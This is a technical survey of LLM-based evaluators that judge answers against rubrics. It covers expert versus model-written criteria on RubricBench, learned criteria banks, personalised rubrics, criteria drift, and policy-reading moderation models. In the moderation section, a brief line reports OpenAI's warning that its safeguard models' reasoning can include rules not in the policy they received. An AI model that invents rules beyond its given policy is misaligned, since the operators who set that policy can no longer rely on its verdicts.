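Without criteria, Gemini-3-Pro did little better than guessing and DeepSeek-v3.2 did worse than guessing, so the surface features clearly mislead models. Gemini-3-Pro gained only three points when it wrote its own criteria, and the experts' criteria added another 22 points.

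Scores without criteria are low partly because some pairs were selected after models had reasoned badly about them. On ordinary pairs, evaluators do much better and expert criteria help less. But selection doesn't explain why the same evaluators judged the same pairs so much better when given the experts' criteria.

Sampling more sets of its own criteria did not improve GPT-4o-mini's score, which was 48.0% with four sets and 46.8% with 32. Gemini-3-Flash scored 75.4% with only two randomly chosen expert criteria per request, well above its best score with criteria it wrote itself.

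Zhang and colleagues also found that five methods of generating criteria, including prompts based on OpenRubrics and Auto-Rubric, recovered between 26% and 54% of the experts' criteria. Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing on the experts' lists. The paper calls these hallucinations, but like the unmatched criteria in GER-Eval, they may still be sensible, so the expert criteria that the methods missed are the more serious problem.

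### An impossible request

One user in RubricBench asks for generic Java code that converts SQL queries into MongoDB queries and handles "all the cases". Answer A gives a partial converter but presents it as complete. Answer B explains that covering every case isn't realistic and offers code for a limited set of queries.

The experts' criteria require an answer to acknowledge the problem, state which queries it supports and which it leaves out, and provide code for the supported ones. Answer B does all of this, so it correctly wins under these criteria. The model's criteria require complete coverage, as well as a particular parsing library and programming pattern that the user didn't mention. Under them, answer A wins, and answer B loses marks for saying which queries it leaves out.

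Each of the model's criteria is specific and easy to check, but the whole list rests on the assumption that the request can be met. A similar problem arises when a user asks what the savings on 120,000 will be over 30 years without giving an interest rate. The experts favour asking for the rate, but the model's criteria check the arithmetic and so favour an answer calculated at an assumed 3%.

This problem is worst on safety pairs. With criteria generated by an OpenRubrics-style prompt, Gemini-3-Flash chose the better answer in 25.3% of them, about half the rate expected by chance. With expert-written criteria, it did so in 91.3%. When a request is harmful, an answer that complies can meet every item on a checklist of what the user asked for, while a refusal fails it.

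### Correct criteria, wrong verdicts

Even with expert criteria, the best evaluator in the table was wrong about 15% of the time. To find out how much of that error came from applying the criteria, Zhang and colleagues had both people and Gemini judge 100 pairs with each kind of list.

| | Expert criteria | Gemini's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Human evaluators | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

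Human evaluators scored 31 points lower with Gemini's criteria than with expert criteria, while replacing the human evaluators with Gemini lowered the score by only 7 to 9 points. The choice of criteria therefore mattered much more on these pairs than who applied them, although 100 pairs are too few for precise estimates.

The evaluator sometimes misapplied the criteria. In one case, the experts required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The evaluator noted that one answer did not include one, but chose that answer anyway because it had the better explanation. In another case, both answers met every criterion, so the evaluator added a new one to separate them.

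A developer could prevent the first error by marking some criteria as mandatory, since the reasoning models in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* nearly always followed an explicit rule for combining criterion scores. Preventing the second requires either giving the model a rule for ties or allowing it to declare a tie.

Evaluators also misjudge individual criteria. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,486 cases, each with an instruction, an answer and one criterion that people had written or checked. The 1,452 hard cases are those on which four strong models kept disagreeing. Scores are balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on met and unmet criteria, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-4o scored 84.4% on the easy cases but 56.0% on the hard ones. GPT-5.1 scored 72.3% on the hard cases, Gemini-3-Pro 83.0% and o3 84.8%.

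The figure for o3 overstates its accuracy because o3 was one of the two models that set the verdicts counted as correct for the hard cases. People agreed with the benchmark's verdicts on 85% of a sample of 160 easy and hard cases, so a score in the eighties is near the limit of what the labels can measure.

Evaluators make similar mistakes on tasks in which a model does research or edits software. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes evaluators that overlook stated requirements or add their own. One ignored a criterion's language requirement and rewarded an answer for being in English, because the user had written in English.

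### Support Vector Rubrics: learning what decides close cases

In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that models' own criteria do so badly on RubricBench because they describe qualities of good answers in general, such as clarity and completeness. Two close answers may both have these qualities, so the verdict depends on something more specific. They instead infer criteria from preference pairs and use the same pairs to learn how much each criterion should count.

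The name comes from support vector machines, a type of classifier whose boundary between two classes depends on the examples closest to it. The method has six steps:

1. A model sees a request with its preferred and rejected answers and proposes two to six criteria that the preferred answer meets better. A program merges near-duplicates into a shared bank.
2. For each criterion in the bank, an evaluator decides whether each answer passes and which answer is better. A program turns this into a number z between −1.25 and 1.25. A difference in passing counts for 1 and the preference for 0.25.
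3. A small neural network, the selector, looks at the words of the request and decides which criteria apply. A separate weight records how important each criterion is across all requests.
4. After training the selector and the weights, a program finds the pairs that the system still gets wrong or gets right only narrowly. For each of these, a model writes a plausible but worse alternative to the preferred answer.
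5. The model proposes new criteria from these difficult pairs, and a program removes criteria that are redundant or rarely useful. The method goes through three rounds of training.
6. For a new request, the selector picks six criteria before the evaluator sees any answers.

The evaluator's verdict depends on the margin between answers a and b to a request x:

F(x, a, b) = Σ αᵢ(x) × wᵢ × zᵢ(x, a, b)

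Here αᵢ(x) is the selector's value for criterion i, wᵢ is the criterion's weight, and zᵢ is positive when a does better than b on criterion i. The α values sum to 1 across the bank, and most are zero. The evaluator chooses a if F is positive and b if negative.

The request to convert SQL shows how this could work, using invented criteria and numbers. Answer a is the honest one, and answer b is the one that claims to handle everything.

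| Criterion | α | w | z | α × w × z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits what it cannot do | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.25 | 1.500 |
| Claims to cover every case requested | 0.3 | 0.5 | −1.25 | −0.188 |
| Has a clear structure | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.013 |

The honest answer wins by about 1.30. If all three criteria counted equally, the z values would sum to −0.25 and the other answer would win.

Training adjusts the selector and the weights to reduce the average of log(1 + e^(−F)) over the labelled pairs, where F is the margin in favour of the preferred answer. This penalty is 0.24 for a margin of 1.30 and 0.83 for a margin of −0.25. A second penalty discourages the selector from choosing similarly worded criteria.

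Sun and colleagues tested the method on RubricBench with GPT-OSS-120B as the evaluator throughout.

| | No criteria | Its own criteria | Learned bank | Expert criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 44.6% | 54.7% | 81.8% | 80.6% |
| Instruction following | 69.4% | 69.4% | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| Science and maths | 60.8% | 64.4% | 82.4% | 83.6% |
| Code | 58.7% | 59.0% | 83.4% | 86.4% |
| Safety | 60.0% | 48.8% | 83.8% | 92.5% |
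| **Overall** | **55.2%** | **59.0%** | **82.8%** | **83.1%** |

The learned bank almost matched the expert criteria overall, even though no one wrote criteria for the individual requests. Four other evaluators that were not involved in training scored between 77.4% and 82.4% with the same bank.

The clear shortfall is in safety. The difference is 8.7 points, but that amounts to only seven of RubricBench's roughly 80 safety pairs. A plausible reason for it is that HelpSteer3, the source of the training pairs, contains few refusals, and only 33 of the bank's 1,024 criteria concern safety.

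Giving the selected criteria equal weights lowered the method's accuracy by 18.5 points, to 64.3%. Asking the model what makes a good answer, instead of what separates the two answers, lowered it by 9.3 points, to 73.5%. Dropping the focus on difficult pairs lowered it by 5.2 points, and dropping the artificial bad answers lowered it by 3.8.

Even the version with general criteria scored 73.5%, well above the 59.0% for the evaluator's own criteria. So the labels seem at least as useful for deciding which criteria to trust as for finding new ones.

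### What lies behind the 82.8%

This is the strongest result for inferred criteria on hard cases, but Sun and colleagues needed 36,591 preference pairs from HelpSteer3 to train the system, including a small share held back for checking. The experiment gives no evidence that a model could infer an equally good bank of criteria from five or fifty labelled examples.

HelpSteer3 is also one of the three sources of RubricBench. A filter removed the 4.86% of training examples that shared long runs of text with the test pairs, but the same people labelled both sets. The system may therefore have learned their preferences, which would give it an advantage over the experts, who wrote criteria from the requests alone.

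The breakdown by category gives some evidence against this explanation. On pairs labeled general, code or STEM, which are among HelpSteer3's categories, the expert criteria were right seven more times than the learned bank. On the remaining pairs, the bank was right four more times. If familiar annotators explained the result, the pattern should probably be reversed, assuming the category names indicate where the pairs came from.

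The bank also did not reproduce the experts' criteria. The two sets led to different verdicts on 26.8% of the pairs, and each set was right in about half of those cases. Two evaluators with the same accuracies but unrelated errors would disagree on about 28%, so the two sets made almost independent mistakes despite their similar overall accuracy.

The cases where the two sets disagree show what each lacks. One user asked for a polished version of a personal statement, and the learned criteria favoured neatly formatted suggestions over an actual rewrite, because no criterion in the bank covered whether the answer did what the user requested. Another user wanted a short, polite email, but the expert criteria rewarded completeness and led the evaluator to choose a reply full of unrequested topics.

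How the bank works on RubricBench is also puzzling. Using only the highest-ranked criterion for each request still gave 81.5% accuracy. Coding, science and maths make up nearly half of the benchmark, but the selector chose criteria specific to them in only 34 of the 45,693 selections that Sun and colleagues counted. General criteria must therefore have decided nearly all the coding pairs.

Sun and colleagues suggest that hard pairs often depend on one decisive quality. The bank may also benefit from how RubricBench was filtered. Many of the benchmark's rejected answers are longer or more elaborate than the preferred ones, so a criterion against unrequested material would often identify the preferred one, whatever the subject. An evaluator that simply chooses the shorter answer would be a useful control, but the paper doesn't include one.

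Results on three ordinary reward benchmarks make the second explanation more plausible. Across RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, the evaluator averaged 87.2% with the learned bank and 87.0% without criteria. Its average fell to 78.5% when it used criteria it had written itself, so a model can judge ordinary pairs less accurately with its own checklist than without one.

The average gain is small, but accuracy on some tests rose or fell by more. The bank raised accuracy from 67.5% to 81.9% on RewardBench 2's test of precise instruction following. It lowered accuracy from 91.4% to 82.8% on RewardBench's safety test and from 83.3% to 72.4% on RewardBench 2's, so a developer who cared about refusals would be better off without this bank.

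### Rubricon: refining model-written criteria without preference labels

Collecting tens of thousands of preferences is impractical for many tasks. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, try to improve model-written criteria using only models. Their method starts with sample answers to the request from a strong model and a weak one, and assumes that the strong model's answers are usually better. The usefulness of a criterion c is then its strong-weak edge:

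e(c) = (share of strong answers that pass) − (share of weak answers that pass)

If 80% of the strong answers and 30% of the weak ones pass a criterion, its edge is 0.5. The edge is 0 if every answer passes, and negative if weak answers pass more often than strong ones.

A model drafts five lists of criteria, and a program keeps the list with the highest average edge. The model then fills gaps in that list with criteria from the other drafts and requirements from the request. To find loopholes, it writes a bad answer that the list might miss and another answer that satisfies every criterion so far. A separate reviewer, which sees only the request and one of these answers, identifies what is wrong or missing, and the model turns those faults into new criteria. Finally, a program removes any criterion that has an edge below −0.10 or that an evasive answer could satisfy.

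To test the lists, Tkachenko and colleagues ranked answers from eight models using both the generated criteria and those written by experts. Across four benchmarks in fields such as finance, law and medicine, the average Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.428, compared with 0.393 for the best rival method. The first drafts of the generated criteria had averaged 0.359, so refinement helped, but the generated and expert criteria still ranked many answers differently.

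For two of the four benchmarks, the model also received expert-written reasoning or sample answers. The method doesn't depend on this help, since the correlations on the other two benchmarks were 0.424 and 0.385.

On RubricBench, Rubricon chose the preferred answer in 59.8% of the pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.10. An AI agent with no restrictions on how it wrote criteria scored 59.3%, a difference well within the margin of error. The strong-weak edge may be a poor guide on these pairs because strong models also write longer, more polished answers. A criterion that rewards polish can therefore have a high edge but favor the wrong answer in a pair chosen because polish is misleading.

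Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review and improve the generated lists. They present the method as a way to save experts' time, and the evidence supports that use better than it supports replacing experts.

### RubricRAG: borrowing criteria from similar requests

*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) searches for the past requests most similar to a new one and puts them, with their expert-written criteria, into a model's prompt as examples. The model then writes criteria for the new request.

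In one experiment, Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, wrote criteria for 300 HealthBench conversations. A physician's answer to each conversation was then scored with both the generated criteria and physician-written ones. The Spearman correlation between the scores was 0.426 with no examples, 0.466 with random examples and 0.545 with similar ones. Compared with no examples, similar ones reduced the share of physicians' criteria that the model missed from 56% to 41%, by an automatic measure of similarity. They also reduced the share of generated criteria with no counterpart on the physicians' lists, but the generated lists became more repetitive.

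In one conversation, a woman is in labour at a small rural health post with no surgical unit. Without examples, the model wrote general criteria about urgency and transfer to hospital. When given similar cases as examples, it added practical points such as a transport plan and emergency supplies. It still missed the physicians' instructions for specific emergencies, such as raising the hips if the umbilical cord comes out first. Its criteria also rewarded advice to transfer and separately penalised the lack of it, which counts the same point twice.

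*From Cases to Criteria* (Deng, Huang and Zhao, 2026) reports an outside test on 230 RubricBench pairs, with the expert criteria for 917 other requests available as examples. Qwen3.7-flash wrote the non-expert criteria, and a separate model judged the answers. Accuracy was 47.1% with criteria written from the request alone, 50.7% with RubricRAG and 75.1% with the experts' own criteria.

RubricRAG matches requests by topic, which is probably a weakness. Suppose a user wants a hotel for two nights for at most $300 in total, including taxes and fees. The most similar past request may set a limit of $300 per night, while the useful criterion, that the total must include every charge, comes from a restaurant booking. Deng and colleagues' RubricDuo breaks past lists of criteria into general requirements, such as staying within a budget, and searches by both requirement and topic. RubricDuo reached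 53.3%.

When a newer model, Qwen3.8-flash, wrote criteria from the request alone, they reached 54.9%. With the same model, RubricRAG reached 55.5% and RubricDuo 55.9%, differences no larger than the variation between runs. Switching to the better model therefore helped more than retrieval had, and the examples added nothing useful that the model couldn't supply itself. All three results were still about 20 points below those of the experts' criteria.

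### Meeting the model's criteria but not the experts'

*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) tested whether answers edited to satisfy model-written criteria would also satisfy an expert, which correlations and matching scores don't show. GPT-5.6-Terra answered 105 HealthBench questions, then revised each answer as little as possible to meet every criterion on a model-written list. The researchers counted how many of the physicians' criteria the revised answers met that the original answers had not.

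Revising the answers to meet model-written criteria did little to help them meet the physicians' criteria. After revision with Opus-5's criteria, the answers met 11% of the physicians' criteria they had previously failed. Criteria from Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced no statistically significant gain. When GPT-5.6-Terra instead revised the answers to fail every model-written criterion, they also failed 55% to 70% of the physicians' criteria they had previously met.

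Part of this contrast is unsurprising, because an answer that fails everything on a sensible list is probably bad by any standard. The weak gains are more informative, because a strong model's first answer already covers the obvious points and what it still lacks is often on only one of the lists. Revising answers to meet the physicians' criteria did not reliably raise their scores on the model-written lists either. The experiment therefore shows that the lists require different improvements, but it does not show which improvements would help a patient more.

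The experiment also casts doubt on another way of testing generated criteria. Dhole and Agichtein checked whether physicians' answers scored higher than deliberately bad ones on their criteria, but Skalnes and colleagues found that this happened only about 60% of the time even on the physicians' criteria. Deng and colleagues got 56% with the same kind of test. So when a generated list doesn't score the physician's answer higher, its result may still match that of the experts' criteria.

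## Which approach adapts better to new tasks, new users and changed standards?

The table shows what someone has to redo when an evaluator moves to a new task, serves a new user, or follows a changed standard.

| What changes | Developer-written criteria | Inferred criteria |
|---|---|---|
| The task | Describe the new task and write its criteria | Score some outputs from the new task and infer again |
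| The user | Find out what the user wants and edit the criteria or their weights | Collect that user's own scores, preferences or comments |
| The standard, by decision | Edit the rule | Rescore the examples that the rule affects |
| The standard, gradually | Notice the change, then edit the criteria | Notice the change, then rescore the older examples |

Under either approach, someone also needs fresh human labels to check that the adapted evaluator works.

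### A new task

For a familiar kind of text, a developer only has to describe the task in a sentence and name a few well-known criteria, because strong models gain little from a definition of fluency. Inferring the criteria requires labeled examples. Xu and colleagues tested how many Active-Critic needs by running the Orca2-13B version with five scored examples, then with 5%, 15% and 25% of each benchmark.

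Agreement with human scores kept improving beyond five examples, and the extra labels helped more for news summaries and dialogue than for restaurant sentences and short stories. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the longer texts and wider range of topics in the summaries and dialogue. Another possible reason is that labeling the same percentage of each benchmark produced very different numbers of labels: 5% is 80 summaries in SummEval but only 18 responses in the dialogue benchmark.

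The extra labels probably did little to improve the criteria, since at most 25 examples shape them. On SummEval, any improvement as the labels increased from 80 to 400 must have come almost entirely from the search for demonstrations.

Active-Critic reused its SummEval prompts on Newsroom to test whether inferred criteria carry over to new data without new labels. With GPT-4, the average of the three correlations with human scores was 0.668, compared with 0.606 for a plain prompt. With GPT-3.5, it was 0.593, compared with 0.498. Active-Critic therefore kept most of its SummEval advantage with GPT-4 and about half of it with GPT-3.5.

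This tests near transfer, because both collections consist of news summaries. A developer could have reused a written prompt just as easily, and Xu and colleagues did not try SummEval's own four criteria on Newsroom with the rest of Active-Critic unchanged. A generic list of criteria should also transfer well. If the list had captured habits peculiar to SummEval's raters, it should have worked less well for other people's scores. Applying the prompts to short stories, or to summaries for readers with unusual needs, would be a harder test.

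For a less familiar task, a developer can have a model draft the criteria and then edit the draft. *Who Validates the Validators?* compared EvalGen, a tool that uses this procedure, with an older system that generated and selected all its checks automatically. The two tasks were extracting information from transcripts of medical calls and writing product descriptions for online shoppers.

For the product descriptions, the automatic system produced nine checks that caught 49% of the bad outputs, while EvalGen produced four that caught 73%. Both sets wrongly rejected 39% of the good outputs. On the medical task, both sets caught 33% of the bad outputs and wrongly rejected 10% of the good ones, but EvalGen needed three checks instead of five. EvalGen also used only 16 graded outputs per task, while the automatic system had the grades for all 84 or 100, depending on the task.

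The researchers both graded the outputs and chose EvalGen's criteria, so the criteria were likely to suit the grades. Even so, the result suggests that a few minutes of deleting and adding criteria can help more than dozens of extra labels.

### A new user

Suppose two editors at a news organisation score five summaries of the same article. The first runs the website and likes background detail. The second writes phone alerts and wants summaries of no more than 30 words. Neither accepts false statements. The longer summaries contain more detail. The summaries and scores below are invented.

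| Summary | Words | False statement? | Website editor | Alerts editor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | no | 65 | 95 | 80 |
| B | 60 | no | 80 | 65 | 72.5 |
| C | 90 | no | 95 | 35 | 65 |
| D | 20 | yes | 10 | 45 | 27.5 |
| E | 70 | yes | 35 | 5 | 20 |

The Spearman correlation between the two editors is only 0.10. An evaluator that reproduced their average scores exactly would have a correlation of 0.90 with the alerts editor but 0.50 with the website editor. Pooling the labels therefore produces an evaluator that matches the alerts editor much better than the website editor, even though nobody chose to favor the alerts editor.

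With developer-written criteria, both prompts could include the rule that a summary loses 50 points for a false statement. The website editor's prompt would add that an accurate summary earns more for useful background, and the alerts editor's would add that it loses a point for every word over 30. Asking both editors for a list of criteria might not reveal this difference, because both could answer "accurate, informative and concise".

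An evaluator that infers criteria would need separate scores from each editor, and five scores might not be enough. The website editor's scores fit a preference for detail and a preference for length equally well. To tell which preference the editor has, the evaluator would need the editor to score a long summary full of padding or explain one of the existing scores in a sentence.

Experiments with real people have found that evaluators predict a person's judgements slightly better when they see examples of that person's past ones. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,200 judgements from 32 trained annotators, who compared pairs of chatbot responses and could prefer either one or choose "neutral". The evaluators, which included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other older models, saw one to eight of a person's past judgements and had to predict that person's new ones. The study tested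 only the use of examples, since no step inferred written criteria from them.

A person's own examples predicted their judgments better than another person's examples did, by 2.8 percentage points for harmlessness and 4.4 points for helpfulness. Accuracy hardly improved beyond four examples. Adding the annotators' spoken explanations of their choices raised average accuracy from 48.9% to 50.5% on harmlessness and from 50.1% to 53.7% on helpfulness. The explanations took about five times as long to collect as logs of clicks and reading time, but the logs tended to make predictions worse.

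The best recommended setting reached 58.1% on harmlessness, up from 48.2% for the same model without examples. Averaged over all settings, however, the evaluators did not reliably beat a rule that always predicts each person's most frequent answer. They were particularly weak when an annotator disagreed with the majority, which is where personalisation matters most. In those cases they predicted the annotator's answer 36% to 37% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among three answers.

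*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether putting a user's preferences into words helps. The method starts with roughly 5 to 15 preference pairs per user. A model guesses why the user preferred one answer, and a program keeps the explanations that led to correct predictions. The model then writes a description of the user, or persona, and the program selects the most informative pairs as demonstrations.

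The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B, now an old model, on new pairs from two sets of users. Chatbot Arena collects votes on chatbot answers, and PRISM focuses on values and controversial opinions.

| Information about the user | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Persona only | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Selected examples only | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Persona and examples | 62.0% | 57.0% |

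The examples improved accuracy but the persona did not. The persona seemed to help the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on Chatbot Arena, where accuracy rose from 53.7% to 57.4%, but the margin of error was about four points. All the figures are low, partly because Ryan and colleagues kept only pairs on which five automatic evaluators strongly disagreed.

These results suggest that a written summary can lose information that the examples contain. They do not show that a rubric inferred for each user would fail, because a rubric would state directly what the user wants from a particular answer, while an evaluator given a persona has to work that out.

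In *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) infer a rubric for each user from texts the user has written, so the user doesn't have to score anything. A model proposes criteria from a sample of these texts and checks each criterion against every text in the sample. At the strictest setting, it keeps only the criteria that all the texts meet. For example, if all ten emails in a user's sample greet the recipient by name but only six mention a deadline, the model keeps the criterion about greetings and drops the one about deadlines.

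This filter would also keep criteria that almost any competent text meets, such as correct spelling. Qiu and colleagues therefore train the model to write rubrics that give the user's real text a higher score than imitations by other models. The method suits a writing assistant that should sound like its user, but it suits the two editors less well because what people write can differ from what they want to read or publish.

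Fitting an evaluator to a new user from examples is thus possible but still imprecise. If the user can state the difference in a sentence, as the alerts editor can, writing it down takes less work and is more reliable. But people often cannot state their standards until they have seen some outputs.

### Criteria drift

*Who Validates the Validators?* observed this difficulty directly in a user study of nine practitioners who had built products on language models. GPT-3.5 Turbo had extracted up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets and written a sentence about each name. The participants had up to 40 minutes to build automatic checks for these outputs while thinking aloud. They could ask GPT-4 to suggest criteria, write their own, or begin by grading some outputs as good or bad.

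Eight of the nine participants were pleased that the suggested criteria matched what they wanted, but five of those eight still changed their criteria once they were grading. Sometimes they wanted to add a criterion because they had noticed a new kind of fault, and sometimes they reinterpreted an existing one. Two participants, for example, first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later decided it was enough for most items to be proper nouns.

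Two participants interpreted the rule against hashtags differently. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one wanted the model to leave out Nike altogether, and the other wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. Both accepted the same written criterion and received the same check, which looked for the symbol. The check matched the second participant's grades but not those of the first, who had worked out the intended meaning only while grading.

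Criteria drift causes problems for both approaches. A developer who writes the criteria before seeing any outputs will probably miss some and define others badly. Labels from a single grading session can also mix two standards. A grader might mark an output with two proper nouns and one other item as bad early in the session and good half an hour later, and the grades alone would not show that the rule had changed. One participant twice marked an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier grades. A model inferring criteria from those grades would learn a standard that the participant no longer held.

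Revisiting the early grades solves part of this problem, and several participants wanted to do so. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) cites criteria drift as a reason to derive scoring criteria from the data instead of asking users for them upfront. This approach helps people who do not yet know their criteria, but it still requires grades that follow one standard.

It is unclear whether criteria would eventually stop changing. The researchers doubt it, because participants adapted their criteria to the outputs they saw, and a new model would produce different outputs. However, they studied only nine people on one short task, and nobody graded long enough to find out.

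### Learning from the outputs or overfitting to them?

Revising criteria after seeing outputs does not always improve them. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked ten experts, ten lay users and five language models to write criteria for a good answer to a request, such as one for breakfast recommendations. All of them then read three model-written answers and revised or extended their criteria. The experts were five dietitians and five mathematics teachers, and the lay users had previously received help from a dietitian or tutor.

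Reading the answers changed the dietitians' criteria. Beforehand, they set nutritional limits, such as a maximum amount of added sugar in a cereal, and wrote no criteria about whether the answer was easy to understand. Afterward, they added an average of 4.2 such criteria each across the three requests.

Some of the new criteria addressed faults in the answers. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer had recommended them for weight loss. Other criteria may have copied a feature of the answers. When one answer opened by saying that a cereal was a poor choice, a dietitian added a requirement to say right away whether a product is ideal. The criteria from experts, lay users and models also began to share some requirements, such as clear headings and bullet points, which had appeared in the answers.

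Szymanski and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a model learns details of its training data that do not apply elsewhere. They ask how much of criteria drift is a real change of standards and how much is a reaction to the outputs at hand. Their experiment cannot separate the two, because everyone working on a request saw the same three answers and nobody revised a list without seeing answers. A study could separate them by showing people different sets of answers, then checking which new criteria several people add independently and which help in judging answers none of them has seen.

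The same concern is stronger for inferred criteria, because they always come from a particular set of outputs. If none of the labelled answers recommends carb cycling, the labels provide no evidence that the raters would object to it, but a dietitian can write a rule against it in advance.

The models in the study had no human scores to learn from, and their later criteria mostly described what was already in the answers. After seeing the nutrition answers, one model wrote a criterion requiring an explanation of how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, a term that a dietitian wanted to avoid. The model could have learned from human scores that the explanation was unwelcome, but only if the raters had consistently marked answers down for it.

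Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria before they see any outputs and, if time and money allow, return later to look for errors and omissions. Writing the criteria first keeps a record of what the experts originally wanted, so a developer can examine each later change. The study did not show that this order produces more accurate evaluators, because it did not use any of the lists of criteria for grading.

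### Standards that rise over months

Standards can also shift across a whole population of raters. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analysed votes on answers from pairs of models that had not changed. Of the 18 unchanged models with enough votes, 17 received significantly more "both are bad" verdicts over time. The average increase was 1.4 percentage points a month, which would be about 17 points over a year. An evaluator fitted to last year's votes could therefore be too lenient by this year's standards, even if it reproduced the old votes perfectly.

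Because the trend was similar for all the models, the researchers could correct for it. For each model, they estimated each month's shift from the pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted the shift from its results. This reduced the average increase to 0.19 points a month. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) applied a similar correction to individual raters, who scored research ideas in two waves. If a person's rating of an unchanged control idea fell by one point, the researchers added one point to that person's later ratings of the other ideas.

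Developers could use the same method to avoid relabelling everything. They would have people regularly regrade the same small set of outputs, then adjust the evaluator's scores by the average change. This works if raters have become stricter in general. If they have become stricter about only one thing, such as invented facts, the developer must revise the criterion or collect labels that reflect the change.

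### A change of rule

Written criteria have a clear advantage when an organisation changes a standard deliberately, because it knows what the new rule is. Suppose the alerts editor raises the limit from 30 words to 60. In a written prompt, the developer changes one number. In the table of labels, three of the five labels are now out of date. Summary B should rise from 65 to 95, C from 35 to 65, and E from 5 to 35.

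Inferred criteria would be as easy to edit as written ones, but the scored demonstrations in a system like Active-Critic would still lead the evaluator to mark down a 60-word summary. The developer would have to correct or remove those demonstrations. Running the search again with the old labels would favour demonstrations that fit the old length limit.

Content moderation is a large-scale example, because platforms often change their rules about what users may post. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open-weight models that take a written policy and a piece of content, reason about how the policy applies, and return a verdict. For example, a video game forum could give the model a policy on posts about cheating and revise it without retraining the model.

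A conventional moderation classifier learns the boundary between allowed and forbidden content from thousands of examples that people have labelled under a policy, without being given the policy itself. When the policy changes, developers must retrain the classifier. OpenAI recommends models that read the policy directly when risks are new or changing, when cases are subtle, or when a platform has too few examples to train a good classifier.

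Labels still have an advantage when the rule is stable and there are enough labels. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can outperform the gpt-oss-safeguard models, but gives no figures for this comparison. Reading a policy and reasoning about it also takes more time and computing power, so OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to decide which content its own policy-reading system should examine.

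The published scores compare the new models with other language models. In one test, a model received several policies at once and had to give the right verdict on every one.

| Model | All verdicts correct |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% |

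These percentages look low partly because the test is strict. If a case involved five policies, a model that was right 86% of the time on each, with independent errors, would get all five right only 47% of the time. Still, the late 2025 results show that changing a policy's text is much easier than ensuring that a model applies it correctly.

The extra training raised the larger model's score by almost 14 points. OpenAI developed the approach in Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched human experts' verdicts. Labels can therefore teach a model to apply written policies in general, so developers can change a policy without collecting a new training set.

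They do need new labels for testing. In the alerts editor example, an evaluator that followed the 60-word limit perfectly would have a Spearman correlation of only 0.87 with the old scores, while one that still enforced the 30-word limit could reach 1. Reading the model's explanations is not enough either. OpenAI warns that its models' reasoning can include rules that are not in the policy they received.

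## What happens to criterion-by-criterion assessment?

Separate scores for each criterion have two uses. They can help an evaluator reach a better overall score, in which case a wrong fluency score does little harm as long as the overall score is right. People can also act on them directly. For example, an editor who sends every summary with a low accuracy score to a fact-checker needs the accuracy score itself to be right. An evaluator can produce good overall scores from unreliable criterion scores, and comparing its results with human overall scores cannot reveal this problem.

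### Criterion scores as steps towards an overall score

Xu and colleagues compared the full version of Active-Critic with the coarser version, which gives only an overall score. Scoring the criteria first raised the average correlation with human overall scores from 0.506 to 0.529 with GPT-4 and from 0.444 to 0.478 with GPT-3.5. Two small open models gained about 0.015 each. With GPT-4, the gain varied by task, from 0.003 on restaurant sentences to 0.036 on short stories.

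With Orca2-13B, they tried a third version, in which the model scores the criteria and a program takes the plain average of the scores. The table gives the mean of the three correlation coefficients.

| | Overall score only | Criterion scores, averaged | Criterion scores, then an overall score from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.492 | 0.505 | 0.536 |
| Dialogue | 0.571 | 0.524 | 0.565 |
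| Restaurant sentences | 0.300 | 0.249 | 0.279 |
| Short stories | 0.450 | 0.455 | 0.491 |
| **Average** | **0.453** | **0.433** | **0.468** |

On every benchmark, letting the model combine the criterion scores worked better than taking their mean. On average, taking the mean did worse even than the version that never scored the criteria. So the criterion scores helped mainly by giving the model something to read before it gave its overall score.

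The model may have combined the scores well by giving more weight to the criteria that matter more, whereas an average counts engagement as much as accuracy. But the prompt for the final step also contains the source and the output again, along with demonstrations that include human overall scores, so the model can override criterion scores that look too harsh or too lenient. Fitting weights to the human scores, as HD-Eval does, would show how much of the gain came from better weighting, but this experiment didn't test that.

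The results on news summaries are the hardest to reconcile with trusting the individual scores. The human overall score there is probably a plain average of four expert ratings, so accurate criterion scores should also have produced a good plain average. One possible defense of the scores is that Active-Critic's list divides the experts' four criteria unevenly. Relevance, coverage and conciseness all fall under what SummEval calls relevance, so averaging gives that quality about three-eighths of the weight.

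### What the ratings of explanations leave open

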